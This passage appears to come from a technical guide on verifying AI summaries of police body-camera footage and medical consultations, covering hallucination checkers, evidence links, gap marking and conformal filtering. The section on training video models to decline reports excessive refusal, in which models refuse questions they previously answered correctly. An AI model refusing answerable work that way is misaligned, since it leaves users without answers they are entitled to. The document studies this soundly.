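An accurate transcript contains no evidence that the woman opened the door or that the officer photographed the window, so the checker flags both claims. If the recognizer invents the man's answer about drinking, the summary's score rises because the transcript supports the false claim 9.

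For this summary, a rate that counts only contradictions would be 10%, and one that counts everything unsupported would be 40%. Neither rate reflects that an invented denial of drinking is more serious than an error about the hour, and neither includes omissions, since the ten verdicts cover only what the summary contains. Claim 4 is both an error and an omission, because the summary gives the time as "about nine" and leaves out what the woman said, "about ten".

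### Checkers that use the video itself

A checker that receives the video can confirm that the officer photographed the window. To measure how well such checkers work, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, built 2,000 test items from 1,090 clips. Each has a true statement and a copy with one detail changed, for instance a closed door that becomes open. The checker passes only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. The table shows six of the fifteen methods tested:

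| Checker | Accepted the true statement | Rejected the altered one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.1% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |

FIFA and EMScore are purpose-built checkers, and the others are general models that were given the video and asked to judge the statement. FIFA takes the standard approach of splitting a text into facts and verifying each one with other models. It rejected most of the altered statements but also more than half of the true ones. EMScore measures how closely the words resemble the frames. Two sentences that differ in one word resemble the frames about equally, which probably explains why it did worse than guessing, at 25%.

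General models now do this job much better than the specialized tools, but actions are still difficult. In the captioning tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed only 55.8% of the items about actions, which are often what people dispute in a police recording.

The clips averaged about 50 seconds, so the checkers did not have to search through a long recording. The altered statements contradicted what the video showed, so the results do not establish how the checkers would treat a claim about a moment when the lens was covered. The results also may not extend to sound, since Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely recognized a silent soundtrack. A checker that receives one frame per second can miss the same half-second shove as the summarizer, and if both use the same model, they also share a prior.

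### What a flag is worth

A checker with respectable accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it flags something. Suppose that 2% of the claims in a set of summaries are unsupported, and that the checker catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 claims, 20 are unsupported, and the checker flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 supported claims. Only 16 of its 65 flags are right:

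*P*(unsupported | flagged) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 25%

These flags still help a reviewer who replays the recording, because one flagged claim in four is unsupported, compared with one in fifty overall. But software that deleted every flagged claim would remove three supported claims for each unsupported one.

Fewer wrong flags would help more than better detection. If the checker caught every unsupported claim, 29% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged only 1% of the supported claims, 62% of its flags would be right.

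By the same arithmetic, checkers with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in how often their flags are right. Chen and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 only four points apart overall. If each model's error rates stayed the same on summaries in which 2% of claims were unsupported, about half of Gemini's flags would be right, but only a tenth of GPT-5's, because GPT-5 rejected so many true statements.

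Readers of an official record care about the whole document, and small error rates add up over its length. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a record with 40 claims contains at least one such claim is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Errors are not independent, since one covered camera lens can cause errors in several neighbouring claims. If a record had 40 claims with an average error rate of 2%, and errors always came in groups of four, the chance of the record containing any unsupported claims would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but each affected record would contain at least four. An average error rate per claim therefore doesn't tell a department how many of its records are affected.

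If a reviewer correctly fixes every unsupported claim that the checker flags, 0.4% of claims remain unsupported, and the chance that a 40-claim record contains at least one falls to 15%, again assuming independence. But the checker also flags some supported claims, so a record with 40 supported claims has an 87% chance of receiving at least one flag. A rule that sends every flagged record back for review would therefore send back nearly all records.

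### Why checkers miss omissions

A checker that goes through a summary claim by claim can't detect what the summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues found that asking it to look for omissions as well hardly works. They built pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 of the pairs they tested, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

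Eight versions of a simple checker, all using the same model, were tested. They differed in whether the prompt asked about accuracy alone or completeness too, whether the answer was yes/no or a score, and whether the software asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often the checker rated the flawed note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half, so that guessing gives 50%. The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% for added or altered facts, and between 50% and 63% for omissions.

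In practice, a checker has only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes/no versions about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt and optimizing it with software did not produce a usable checker either.

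Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a language model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves it no text to attend to. Earlier research on other documents had recovered much of the lost accuracy by inserting a marker wherever something was missing, but a checker can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are. Human reviewers may not have this weakness. In a study Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

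What helped was turning the search for omissions into a series of checks for things that should be present:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The checker looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

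This procedure flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, but only when the model was allowed to reason at length. The full procedure cost 45 cents per note, compared with about 5 cents for the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact instead of returning only a score.

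Most of the gain came from recording a separate verdict for each fact. On a smaller set of pairs, the plain checker gave the note with the omission the lower score in 57% of cases. Adding the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and separate verdicts raised it to 79%. The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, so losing an important fact barely changes an average over about 38 facts.

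The method is weak at detecting invented statements, because adding one doesn't remove any fact from the list. Scoring notes by the share of listed facts they contained identified the note with an added or altered fact only 66% of the time, compared with 94% for the best simple checker. A department using the full procedure would need a second checker for invented content. The single prompt did well on both kinds of error.

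Both methods did poorly on facts that a note normally states twice. When the main statement was missing but a full restatement remained elsewhere, usually under another heading, the full procedure flagged none of 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. A clinician who checks only the examination section would miss the finding, though some readers would not call this an omission.

Results on real notes were less clear. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them. The full procedure flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt's rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%, so each user would have to set the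 threshold using their own notes.

For recordings, the list of facts is limited by its source. A list drawn from the transcript of the visit about the damaged car would not include the officer photographing the window, so a summary could leave that out without triggering a warning. A list drawn from the video would include it only if the model that made the list received the right frames and recognized what they showed.

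## Linking each statement to a moment in the recording

When a checker flags a claim, someone still has to find the right moment in the recording, which can take longer than judging the claim. An evidence link removes this search by pointing to the moment that supposedly supports the claim, such as "3:50" beside the statement that the officer photographed the broken window. The link helps only if it leads to the right moment, but models often answer a question correctly while pointing to the wrong part of the video.

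### Writing first or finding evidence first

One way to add links is to write the summary first and look for support afterwards. The software splits the finished draft into claims, searches the recording or transcript for the passage that best matches each one, and attaches the time of that passage. Claims without a good match get a warning or no link. This step doesn't change the draft's wording, so a developer can add it to an existing product without changing how the product generates summaries.

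When it fails, it usually links a claim to a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support it. In the invented example of the damaged car, a search for evidence that the man had not been drinking leads to 8:20, where the officer asks whether he had been, but the answer is inaudible. The claim then has a link even though the recording contains no evidence for it.

The other design collects evidence first and writes only from that. Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARQUIS*, describe a system of this kind that writes articles from collections of news videos:

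1. A model goes through each video and writes down single observations, with a time where possible and a label for what they come from (picture, on-screen text or speech). Its instructions tell it not to speculate or infer causes.
2. A second model compares each observation with the video and estimates the probability that the video supports it. The software discards observations that score badly.
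3. A language model writes the article from the remaining observations and cites a source for each statement. It never receives the videos.

For the visit about the damaged car, the list of observations would ideally include the officer's question at 8:20 and a note that the answer is inaudible. The writing model would then have no denial to cite. But the writing model can't recover anything the first step missed, and it receives any mistake from that step as if it were evidence, perhaps with a time attached. In the published tests, the versions of MARQUIS that worked from lists of observations didn't use sound, so they would have missed the question as well as the answer.

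The writing model can also add details that were not recorded. In *WikiVideo*, Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) had a language model write articles from text summaries of videos. They withheld the name of the event and told the model not to use outside knowledge, but its article about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire still included details that were in none of the videos. So even with this design, someone has to check the finished text against the list of evidence.

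### Measuring links

Temporal overlap measures how well a link's stretch of time matches the stretch in which the event occurred:

temporal overlap = time that both stretches share / total time that they cover together

Suppose a link runs from 2:10 to 2:40 and the event runs from 2:25 to 2:55. They share 15 seconds and together cover 45, so the overlap is 15/45, or 0.33. This link would pass a test that requires an overlap of 0.3 and fail one that requires 0.5.

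A link with low overlap can still be useful. A one-second link at 2:30 scores only 1/30, or 0.03, but it may show what a reviewer needs. Some researchers therefore measure what share of the linked stretch lies inside the event. By that measure, the one-second link scores 1 and the original link scores 15/30, or 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the link includes the most important moment. If the event is an argument that ends with a shove at 2:50, a reviewer who plays the original link will miss the shove.

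Two further measures cover the whole summary. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, define them for articles written from several sources:

citation precision = claims that their cited source supports / all claims in the text

citation recall = reference facts that the text states and cites to a valid source / all reference facts

(Some other work uses "citation recall" for whether a sentence's citations together support it.)

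Suppose each of the ten claims about the damaged car links to the moment it concerns. Those moments support six of the claims, so citation precision is 60%. If the link for the photograph opened at 10:40 instead of 3:50, precision would fall to 50%, although the recording would still support the claim. For recall, suppose the reference list contains those six facts and two that the summary left out: the woman said "about ten", and the officer asked the man about drinking. Recall is 6/8, or 75%, and the wrong link for the photograph would lower it to 5/8.

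### Right answers and wrong moments

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models answer questions about video without using the relevant moment. For its dataset, NExT-GQA, annotators marked the stretch of video needed to answer each of 8,911 multiple-choice questions. The videos averaged about 40 seconds and the marked stretches about 7. A model passes a question only if its answer is correct and at least half of the stretch it points to lies inside the marked one. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses this rule for its main measure.

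The most accurate of the existing models they analysed, FrozenBiLM, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly but passed only 15.8% of them. People answered 93.3% correctly and passed 82.1%. (The paper's introduction describes the 16% as a share of the correct answers, but the results table shows that it is a share of all questions. As a share of FrozenBiLM's correct answers, it is about 23%.)

Most of these models could not identify a moment themselves, so the researchers took the point in the video to which a model gave the most attention and extended it in both directions. The low score may partly reflect this method, because attention is an imperfect guide to what an answer depends on. However, two other experiments support the same conclusion. A version of the model trained without video still answered 56.7% of the questions correctly. When FrozenBiLM received only frames from outside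 the marked stretch, its accuracy barely changed, at 68.2%.

The researchers also added a component that estimates the relevant stretch and gives its frames more weight before the model answers. This raised FrozenBiLM's accuracy to 70.8% and the share of questions it passed to 17.5%. Finding the moment first helped somewhat, but most correct answers still came with the wrong moment.

Later models have improved unevenly. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026), a method that searches a video for relevant objects step by step, passed 32.1% of the questions. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another recent model, VideoChat-R1.5, answered 77.9% correctly but passed only 9.1%, fewer than FrozenBiLM.

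The EG-VQA benchmark is a harder test, with 11,838 questions about 2,067 videos that average about three minutes. A model has to write its own answer and list the evidence, giving a start time, an end time and a description for each item. An item matches a reference item if the two overlap enough in time and their descriptions are similar enough in meaning. Precision is the share of the model's items that match, recall is the share of reference items that it finds, and the evidence score is the F1 that combines them.

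| | Answers (half credit if partly right) | Evidence score, loosest setting | Evidence score, strictest setting | Average evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (200 questions) | 71.0% | 84.6% | 36.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7% | 28.8% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.0% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

People's scores also drop sharply in the strictest setting, which requires an overlap of 0.5 and closely similar wording. This setting evidently penalizes acceptable differences in phrasing and timing, so GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 2.0% does not mean that 98% of its evidence was useless. But even in the loosest setting, people scored more than three times as high as the model.

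EG-Reasoner is Qwen2.5-VL 7B after further training on this task. Rewarding only correct answers raised the model's answer score from 28.0% to 36.2%, but its average evidence score only from 3.3% to 4.2%. Rewarding the evidence as well produced the scores in the table. A developer who wants good links therefore has to train for them as well as for correct answers.

### Articles that cite whole videos

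The claims in a summary may rest on different kinds of evidence. The WikiVideo dataset covers 52 news events and 398 videos. For each claim and each video, annotators recorded whether the picture, the on-screen text or the sound supported the claim. The average event had about 51 claims. The sound supported 25 of them, the on-screen text 28.5 and the picture 18.3, and some claims had more than one kind of support. A useful link should therefore name the kind of evidence as well as the time. If a summary mentions "a loud bang" and the link is marked "picture only", the reader can tell that either the claim or the link is wrong.

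For a 2026 competition based on an extended version of this dataset, four teams submitted 16 systems that wrote articles in response to 19 requests. The organizers gave every system the relevant videos, so none had to search for them. The results in Martin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task*, include the following:

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Human rating (1 to 5) |
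|---|---|---|---|
| MARQUIS, observations grouped and rewritten | 64.3% | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| MARQUIS, plain list of observations | 60.4% | 23.7% | 2.7 |
| TRACE, third version | 50.7% | 50.3% | 2.7 |
| TRACE, fourth version | 49.8% | 40.5% | 3.8 |
| MARQUIS, repeated questions and answers | 26.8% | 25.8% | 3.8 |

The submission in the first row has the highest citation precision, and the one in the third row has the highest recall. No system came close to citing valid support for everything it wrote, and the most precise one omitted most of the reference facts or failed to cite them properly.

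The version of MARQUIS in the second row listed its observations with their sources and did no rewriting, but by this measure the cited video did not support about 40% of its content. Much of the problem must come from the observations or the scoring, since there was no writing step to introduce errors.

The scoring is a concern because it relied on an automatic checker, CLUE, to judge whether the videos supported each claim. In the MiRAGE study, CLUE was the best checker for claims about combined sound and picture, but it was only 70.1% accurate on them. MARQUIS also used CLUE to discard weak observations before writing. The same model therefore helped choose the evidence and then graded it, which probably inflates MARQUIS's precision score.

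A department should not take its staff's satisfaction with a summary as evidence that the recording supports it. The last system in the table shares the highest human rating despite its low citation scores, partly because it admitted when the videos did not answer a question. Annotators liked this, but it lowered the system's score on the automatic measure. In the earlier MiRAGE study, annotators' ratings of an article's overall quality agreed fairly well with how accurately and fully it matched a reference article (0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1), but hardly at all with whether the videos supported its claims (0.12). That result comes from three versions of one system on ten topics, so the exact figures are uncertain.

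These citations identify a whole video rather than a moment in it. *CRAFT* (2026), another entry in the competition, traced its evidence to short chunks of video, but its software replaced each chunk's identifier with the full video's before submission. This matters little for news clips of about a minute. In a summary of one body-camera recording, however, every claim would cite the same file, so the citations would be useless.

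### Timelines of police footage

Linking statements to moments in a long police recording requires an index of what happens when. In *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) built one for OpenBWC, a project with the police department in Rochester, New York. They divided 15 videos, about 2.2 hours in all, into ten-second windows. Each window gets one label for the setting (patrol vehicle, outdoors, indoors or low visibility) and one for movement (routine, foot pursuit, high activity or unknown).

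For summaries, the labels for low visibility and unknown movement are the most useful part of the design. Annotators labelled 428 windows and marked 19% of them as low visibility because of darkness, blur or something covering the lens. If a summary links a visual claim to such a window, software could warn the reviewer before anyone plays that part of the recording.

The models that assign the labels are not yet reliable enough for this. Their best accuracy on test videos was 78.75% for setting and 88.33% for movement. The movement figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 81% of all labelled windows showed routine movement and none of the models detected a foot pursuit. The most common setting error was labelling a low-visibility window "outdoors", and the most common movement error was labelling an unknown window "high activity". Both errors give a definite description where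 the correct label would have shown that evidence was missing.

The test also left out windows in which the setting or movement changed, which are often the moments reviewers need to find. OpenBWC produces timed transcripts, but connecting them to the visual timeline is future work.

### Links in medical notes

Some commercial products that draft medical notes already offer evidence links. Amazon's documentation for HealthScribe describes links from each sentence of a note to segments of the transcript. Abridge, which sells a similar product to hospitals, describes a feature called Linked Evidence that lets a clinician select part of a note and see the matching transcript or play the audio.

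A link to the audio lets the clinician catch words that the speech recognizer invented, which a link to the transcript can't do. The clinician can play the audio only for as long as the clinic or the company keeps it.

These descriptions come from the companies that sell the products. They explain what a clinician can do with a link, but they are not evidence that busy clinicians open the links or catch errors when they do. A link that nobody opens may even do harm if readers take it as a sign that someone has checked the sentence.

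### What a link cannot establish

A link can lead to the right moment and still not support the statement. In the example of the damaged car, the officer gave her name between 0:15 and 0:30, so a link to those seconds would match the timing of the event exactly. But the camera was saving video without sound, so anyone who opens the link will see the conversation but not hear her name.

A reviewer also has to judge whether the linked clip supports the claim. A clip of a man stepping towards an officer may support "he stepped forward" but not "he lunged" or "he tried to attack her". Even if software links all three sentences to the right clip, the last two may still be wrong.

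Other claims, such as "he pushed first", need more than one link. Questions in EG-VQA average 2.27 separate pieces of evidence. If a summary links "he pushed first" only to the first push the software found, a reviewer will see a real push and may not look for an earlier one.

The claim "he never raised his voice" covers the whole encounter, so no single moment can support it. A link to a calm exchange at 7:10 shows only that he was calm then.

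## Stating what was not recorded

In the example of the damaged car, a reader who follows a link to 8:20 has to work out that the man's answer is missing. A few words in the summary could make this clear. Current models often omit them, and training can make models decline to answer questions even when the answer is in the recording.

### Marks, blanks and coverage statements

Human transcribers routinely mark gaps, usually with "[inaudible]". Researchers who study recorded conversation use a more exact convention devised by the sociologist Gail Jefferson. Empty parentheses mark speech the transcriber could not make out, with a wider space for a longer stretch, and parentheses around words mark words the transcriber is unsure of. Readers can therefore distinguish between silence, unintelligible speech and a guess.

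A summary can use the same kind of mark, preferably with a time and a cause. Claim 9 in the example, the invented denial of drinking, would become "The officer asked the man whether he had been drinking. [Answer inaudible: passing lorry, 8:20.]"

A summary can also include a blank for a person to fill in, such as "[Officer to add: how you introduced yourself]". Axon's Draft One puts bracketed blanks in its police reports, whereas some programs that draft medical notes fill in the missing details themselves. Blanks suit a summary whose signer was at the event. But once the signer replaces a blank with text, that text looks like the rest of the report unless it is marked as memory.

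Marks and blanks need a sentence to sit in. When a jacket covers the lens for a minute and a half, there may be no sentence about that stretch at all, and a reader will assume that nothing happened. A coverage statement deals with this by listing the times and senses for which evidence is missing. For the damaged car it might read as follows, assuming that the software examined one frame per second:

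| Time | Missing | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Sound (the camera saved picture only) | Picture, with the woman at the door from 0:15 |
| 5:00–6:30 | Picture (the officer's jacket covered the lens) | Sound, including a clank at 5:40 |
| 8:20 | The man's answer about drinking (a lorry drowned it out) | Picture, and the officer's question |
| Throughout | Anything outside the camera's view; possibly visible events shorter than a second | Everything else in the 12 minutes |
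| Before and after | Everything | Nothing |

The summarizer should not write this table unaided. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognize most silent soundtracks as silent, but simple software can detect a soundtrack with no signal or a run of black frames, and the camera's log may show whether it was saving sound. The lorry is a harder case because the soundtrack is noisy at that moment. Software could flag places where the speech recognizer's confidence drops, and a person could listen to them.

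Software can also check each claim against the table. Claim 2 reports speech when the recording had no sound, and claim 7 reports a sight when it had no picture, so a simple rule could reject both without asking a model for a confidence estimate. The summary can still include the clank: "A clank is audible at 5:40, while the officer's jacket covered the lens."

### When "no weapon" is a fair claim

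Coverage matters most when a summary states that something did not happen. Suppose that a weapon is present at a certain kind of visit with probability *p*, and that the recording would show it, if it were there, with probability *d*. If the recording shows no weapon, the chance that there was one anyway is

*P*(present | not shown) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6, then in 1,000 visits a weapon is present at 200, and the camera shows it at 120 of those and misses it at 80. No weapon is present at the other 800, so 880 recordings show no weapon. "No weapon is visible" is true of all 880 recordings, but "No weapon was present" is false for 80 of those visits, or about 9%.

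If the lens was covered throughout, *d* is 0 and the chance stays at 20%. If *d* is 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%, and the stronger wording becomes fairly safe.

For an AI summary, *d* is smaller than for a person who watches the whole recording. The camera has to capture the weapon, a sampled frame has to include it, and the model has to recognize it. If those steps succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, *d* is 0.27 and the chance of an unseen weapon is about 15%. Even "no weapon is visible" claims too much, since a weapon may be visible in frames the model never received.

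Nobody knows *p* for a particular doorstep, and people who carry weapons tend to hide them, which lowers *d* in the cases that matter. The formula therefore shouldn't be used to put a percentage in a report, but it can guide the wording by separating well-supported negative claims from poorly supported ones. The man in the example appears at 4:30, and from then on the microphone works except while the lorry passes. The microphone would almost certainly have picked up a shout from someone standing nearby, so "he is not heard shouting" comes close to "he did not shout". The recording doesn't support "he had nothing in his hands" in the same way, because for 90 seconds the camera recorded only the jacket.

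### Training video models to decline

A model has to recognize gaps before it can describe them properly. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) found that video models lacked this ability largely because developers had trained them only on questions answerable from the video. One model correctly said that a video contained no cat, but when asked about the cat's breed, it answered as if there were one.

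To create training examples, the researchers changed one element of a video's description, such as an object, its colour or what someone was doing with it. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question that fitted the altered description and explained why it could not be answered from the real video. The researchers trained three models on 30,000 of these questions and 30,000 ordinary ones, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the right response, or preference training (DPO).

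| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions it declined | Previously correct answers it now refused to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Fine-tuning | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2 | Fine-tuning | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Fine-tuning | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% |

Before training, none of the three recognized the unanswerable questions. The last column shows what Yoon and colleagues call excessive refusal, which varies far more than the gain. After fine-tuning, Video-LLaVA no longer gave half of the answers it used to get right. DPO detected slightly fewer unanswerable questions but caused much less excessive refusal.

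These results provide little evidence about covered lenses, though. When a question asks about the breed of a cat that isn't in the video, the video itself shows that the premise is false. But footage from a covered lens leaves open whether the man put down a metal bar.

In *VirtueBench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle a real gap, the frames that sampling leaves out. They took 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 frames from the same videos, where the videos were long enough, and annotators judged whether each set contained the answer. When it did not, the best of 25 models declined to answer more than 70% of the time, and the worst almost never did. The prompt told the models not to guess. Without that instruction, the rate fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been able to decline at all.

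Ordinary benchmarks may partly explain this. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the frames did not show the answer. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's response stated this and received no credit, while LLaVA-Video 72B's correct guess received credit. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to select those that guess.

### Partial evidence

Many gaps are incomplete, like the one with the clank. Zhang and colleagues, whose questions about everyday clips include 429 with partial evidence, also wrote 631 for which nothing visible bears on the answer. Asked for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of these 631, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4%. Their rates rose to 78.0% and 86.2% when the prompt offered a choice between answering, giving a hedged guess and declining. The table shows results with that second prompt, including those for one open model before and after training:

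| Model | No evidence: declined | Partial evidence: declined | Partial evidence: good guess, marked as a guess | Full evidence: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.0% | 19.6% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 34.8% | 24.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 86.8% | 51.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained to refuse | 99.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained to guess or refuse | 87.3% | 30.8% | 40.4% | 2.1% |

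The two versions were trained on the same data with the same settings, except that one learned to refuse when the evidence was partial and the other learned to give a hedged guess. The refusing version declined nearly every question it should have, but also nearly every question for which the video held a useful clue. The hedging version used most of those clues and refused no more of the answerable questions than the untrained model did.

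The two commercial models had the most trouble with things that were in view but too small or blurred to make out. GPT-6.1 Terra declined about 85% of the unanswerable questions about things out of frame or outside the clip, but only 65.3% of those about illegible details. Such details would include an unreadable number plate or medicine bottle label, the kind of information that people look up in an official record.

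A summary can report the clue itself instead of guessing what caused it or refusing to answer. "A clank is audible" gives the reader everything the recording holds, whereas "he probably put down a metal bar" adds the model's own assumption about the cause, even with "probably".

### Questions that sound cannot answer

In *AQUA-Bench*, Kuan and Lee (2026) asked models for information that a sound can't convey, such as the colour of a barking dog. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 93.8% of the animals correctly but recognized only 64.6% of the impossible questions about the same sounds. When the question was fair but the right animal was missing from the options, it correctly chose "none of the above" only 55.3% of the time. Every model improved when the prompt explained when to choose that option, so here too the models had some ability they weren't using.

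*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, found the opposite fault in OpenAI's 2024 models. When asked about spoken conversations, one version of GPT-4o identified 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but only 12.7% of the questions it called unanswerable actually were. A summarizer with that fault would often mark clear speech as "[inaudible]", and readers would soon ignore the mark.

Conflicting evidence also leads models both to answer when they should abstain and to abstain when they could answer. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models a video, a sound and a written description of the same thing, then replaced some of them with unrelated material. With all three replaced, human annotators judged that about 98% of the questions called for abstention, but no model abstained on more than about 81%. With two replaced, the annotators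 judged nearly all the questions answerable, yet Gemini 2.0 abstained on more than 40% when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. For record-keeping, the second result worries me less than the first, since a summary should report a conflict between sound and picture.

### A model with one stream missing

The officer's silent introduction raises the question of what a model does when a whole stream is missing. In *AVRT*, Araujo, Bhati and colleagues (2026) trained a model on combined reasoning from two others, one given only sound and the other only pictures, then tested it with the sound silenced or the picture blanked. The accuracy of their smaller model fell from 56.3% with both streams to 45.8% without sound and 41.9% without the picture.

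The fall shows that the model used both streams, but not whether it invented the missing one. The researchers report encouraging behaviour, with the model mostly reasoning from the stream it had. They also warn that it may occasionally refer to the absent stream, and that the prompt could affect this.

The published evidence for the restraint is a single example, a question about what two men are doing. With only the picture, the model described a man holding a newspaper. With only the sound, it described turning pages and a brief mention of a crossword. It answered wrongly both times, and in neither printed explanation did it mention that a stream was missing. In the sound-only run it also chose "The man in purple is reading the newspaper", although sound cannot reveal the colour of a man's clothes. It had to pick one of four options, so the format is partly responsible. Still, a summary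 produced this way would include a visual detail even though the recording had no picture.

Other models are less restrained, much as they were when asked to describe silenced clips. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni 7B correctly answered 46.6% of the questions about sounds that had been replaced with silence, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly answered 59.2%.

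### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

Since a model's own decision to decline is unreliable, software can make the decision for it by deleting claims with low confidence scores. The difficulty is where to set the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones. Applied to recordings, their procedure would work like this:

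1. Collect 99 calibration recordings and have the system summarize each one, split the summary into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. Have people check every claim against its recording.
3. For each recording, find the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the unsupported claims. This lies just above the highest score that any unsupported claim received.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from smallest to largest and, for an error target of 10%, take the 90th.
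5. In every new summary, delete the claims that score below that value.

The general rule is to take the cut-off ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of calibration recordings, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A new recording also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the recording comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen cut-off removes every unsupported claim.

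Suppose the chosen threshold is 0.88 and the false denial of drinking scored 0.85. The filter deletes that claim, but it also deletes the claim about the man in the green coat if that scored 0.82, although the camera recorded him clearly.

The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, but with poor scores, more claims have to be removed to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 write five alternative answers and counting how many contained each claim. In short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but roughly half the claims were removed. With recordings, a claim that comes from the prior, such as the officer giving her name, may appear in every draft and so score very high. Calibration would then raise the cut-off further, removing more supported claims.

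Later work applies the idea to descriptions of still images. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) filters claims about a picture and sometimes has to withhold the whole answer. *IntroConformal* (2026) instead guarantees that, on average, the share of unsupported claims among those it keeps will not exceed the target. This guarantee is weaker for a reader who needs the entire document to be right, since a 10% target would allow one unsupported claim in every ten-claim summary.

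Strict targets for unsupported claims lead to many abstentions here too. In the experiments of *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), keeping the rate below 5% made a standard filter abstain on more than 80% of all claims. The paper proposes letting the model examine the image again, for instance by zooming in, before it abstains. Adding this step carelessly kept more claims but broke the guarantee in almost every trial, so the calibration has to account for the second look.

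#### When new recordings are noisier

The argument about 100 equally likely places requires the new recording to resemble the calibration recordings, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose that 80% of the calibration recordings are quiet and 20% are noisy, and that an unsupported claim survives the filter in 5% of quiet cases and 30% of noisy ones. The overall rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

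The promise holds only on average. A team that works nights beside a main road, where every recording is noisy, gets unsupported claims in 30% of its summaries. The software's output doesn't show this, because the scores and the cut-off look the same as before. Separate calibration for noisy recordings would help, but people would have to check another set of summaries claim by claim, against the recordings and not just the transcripts.

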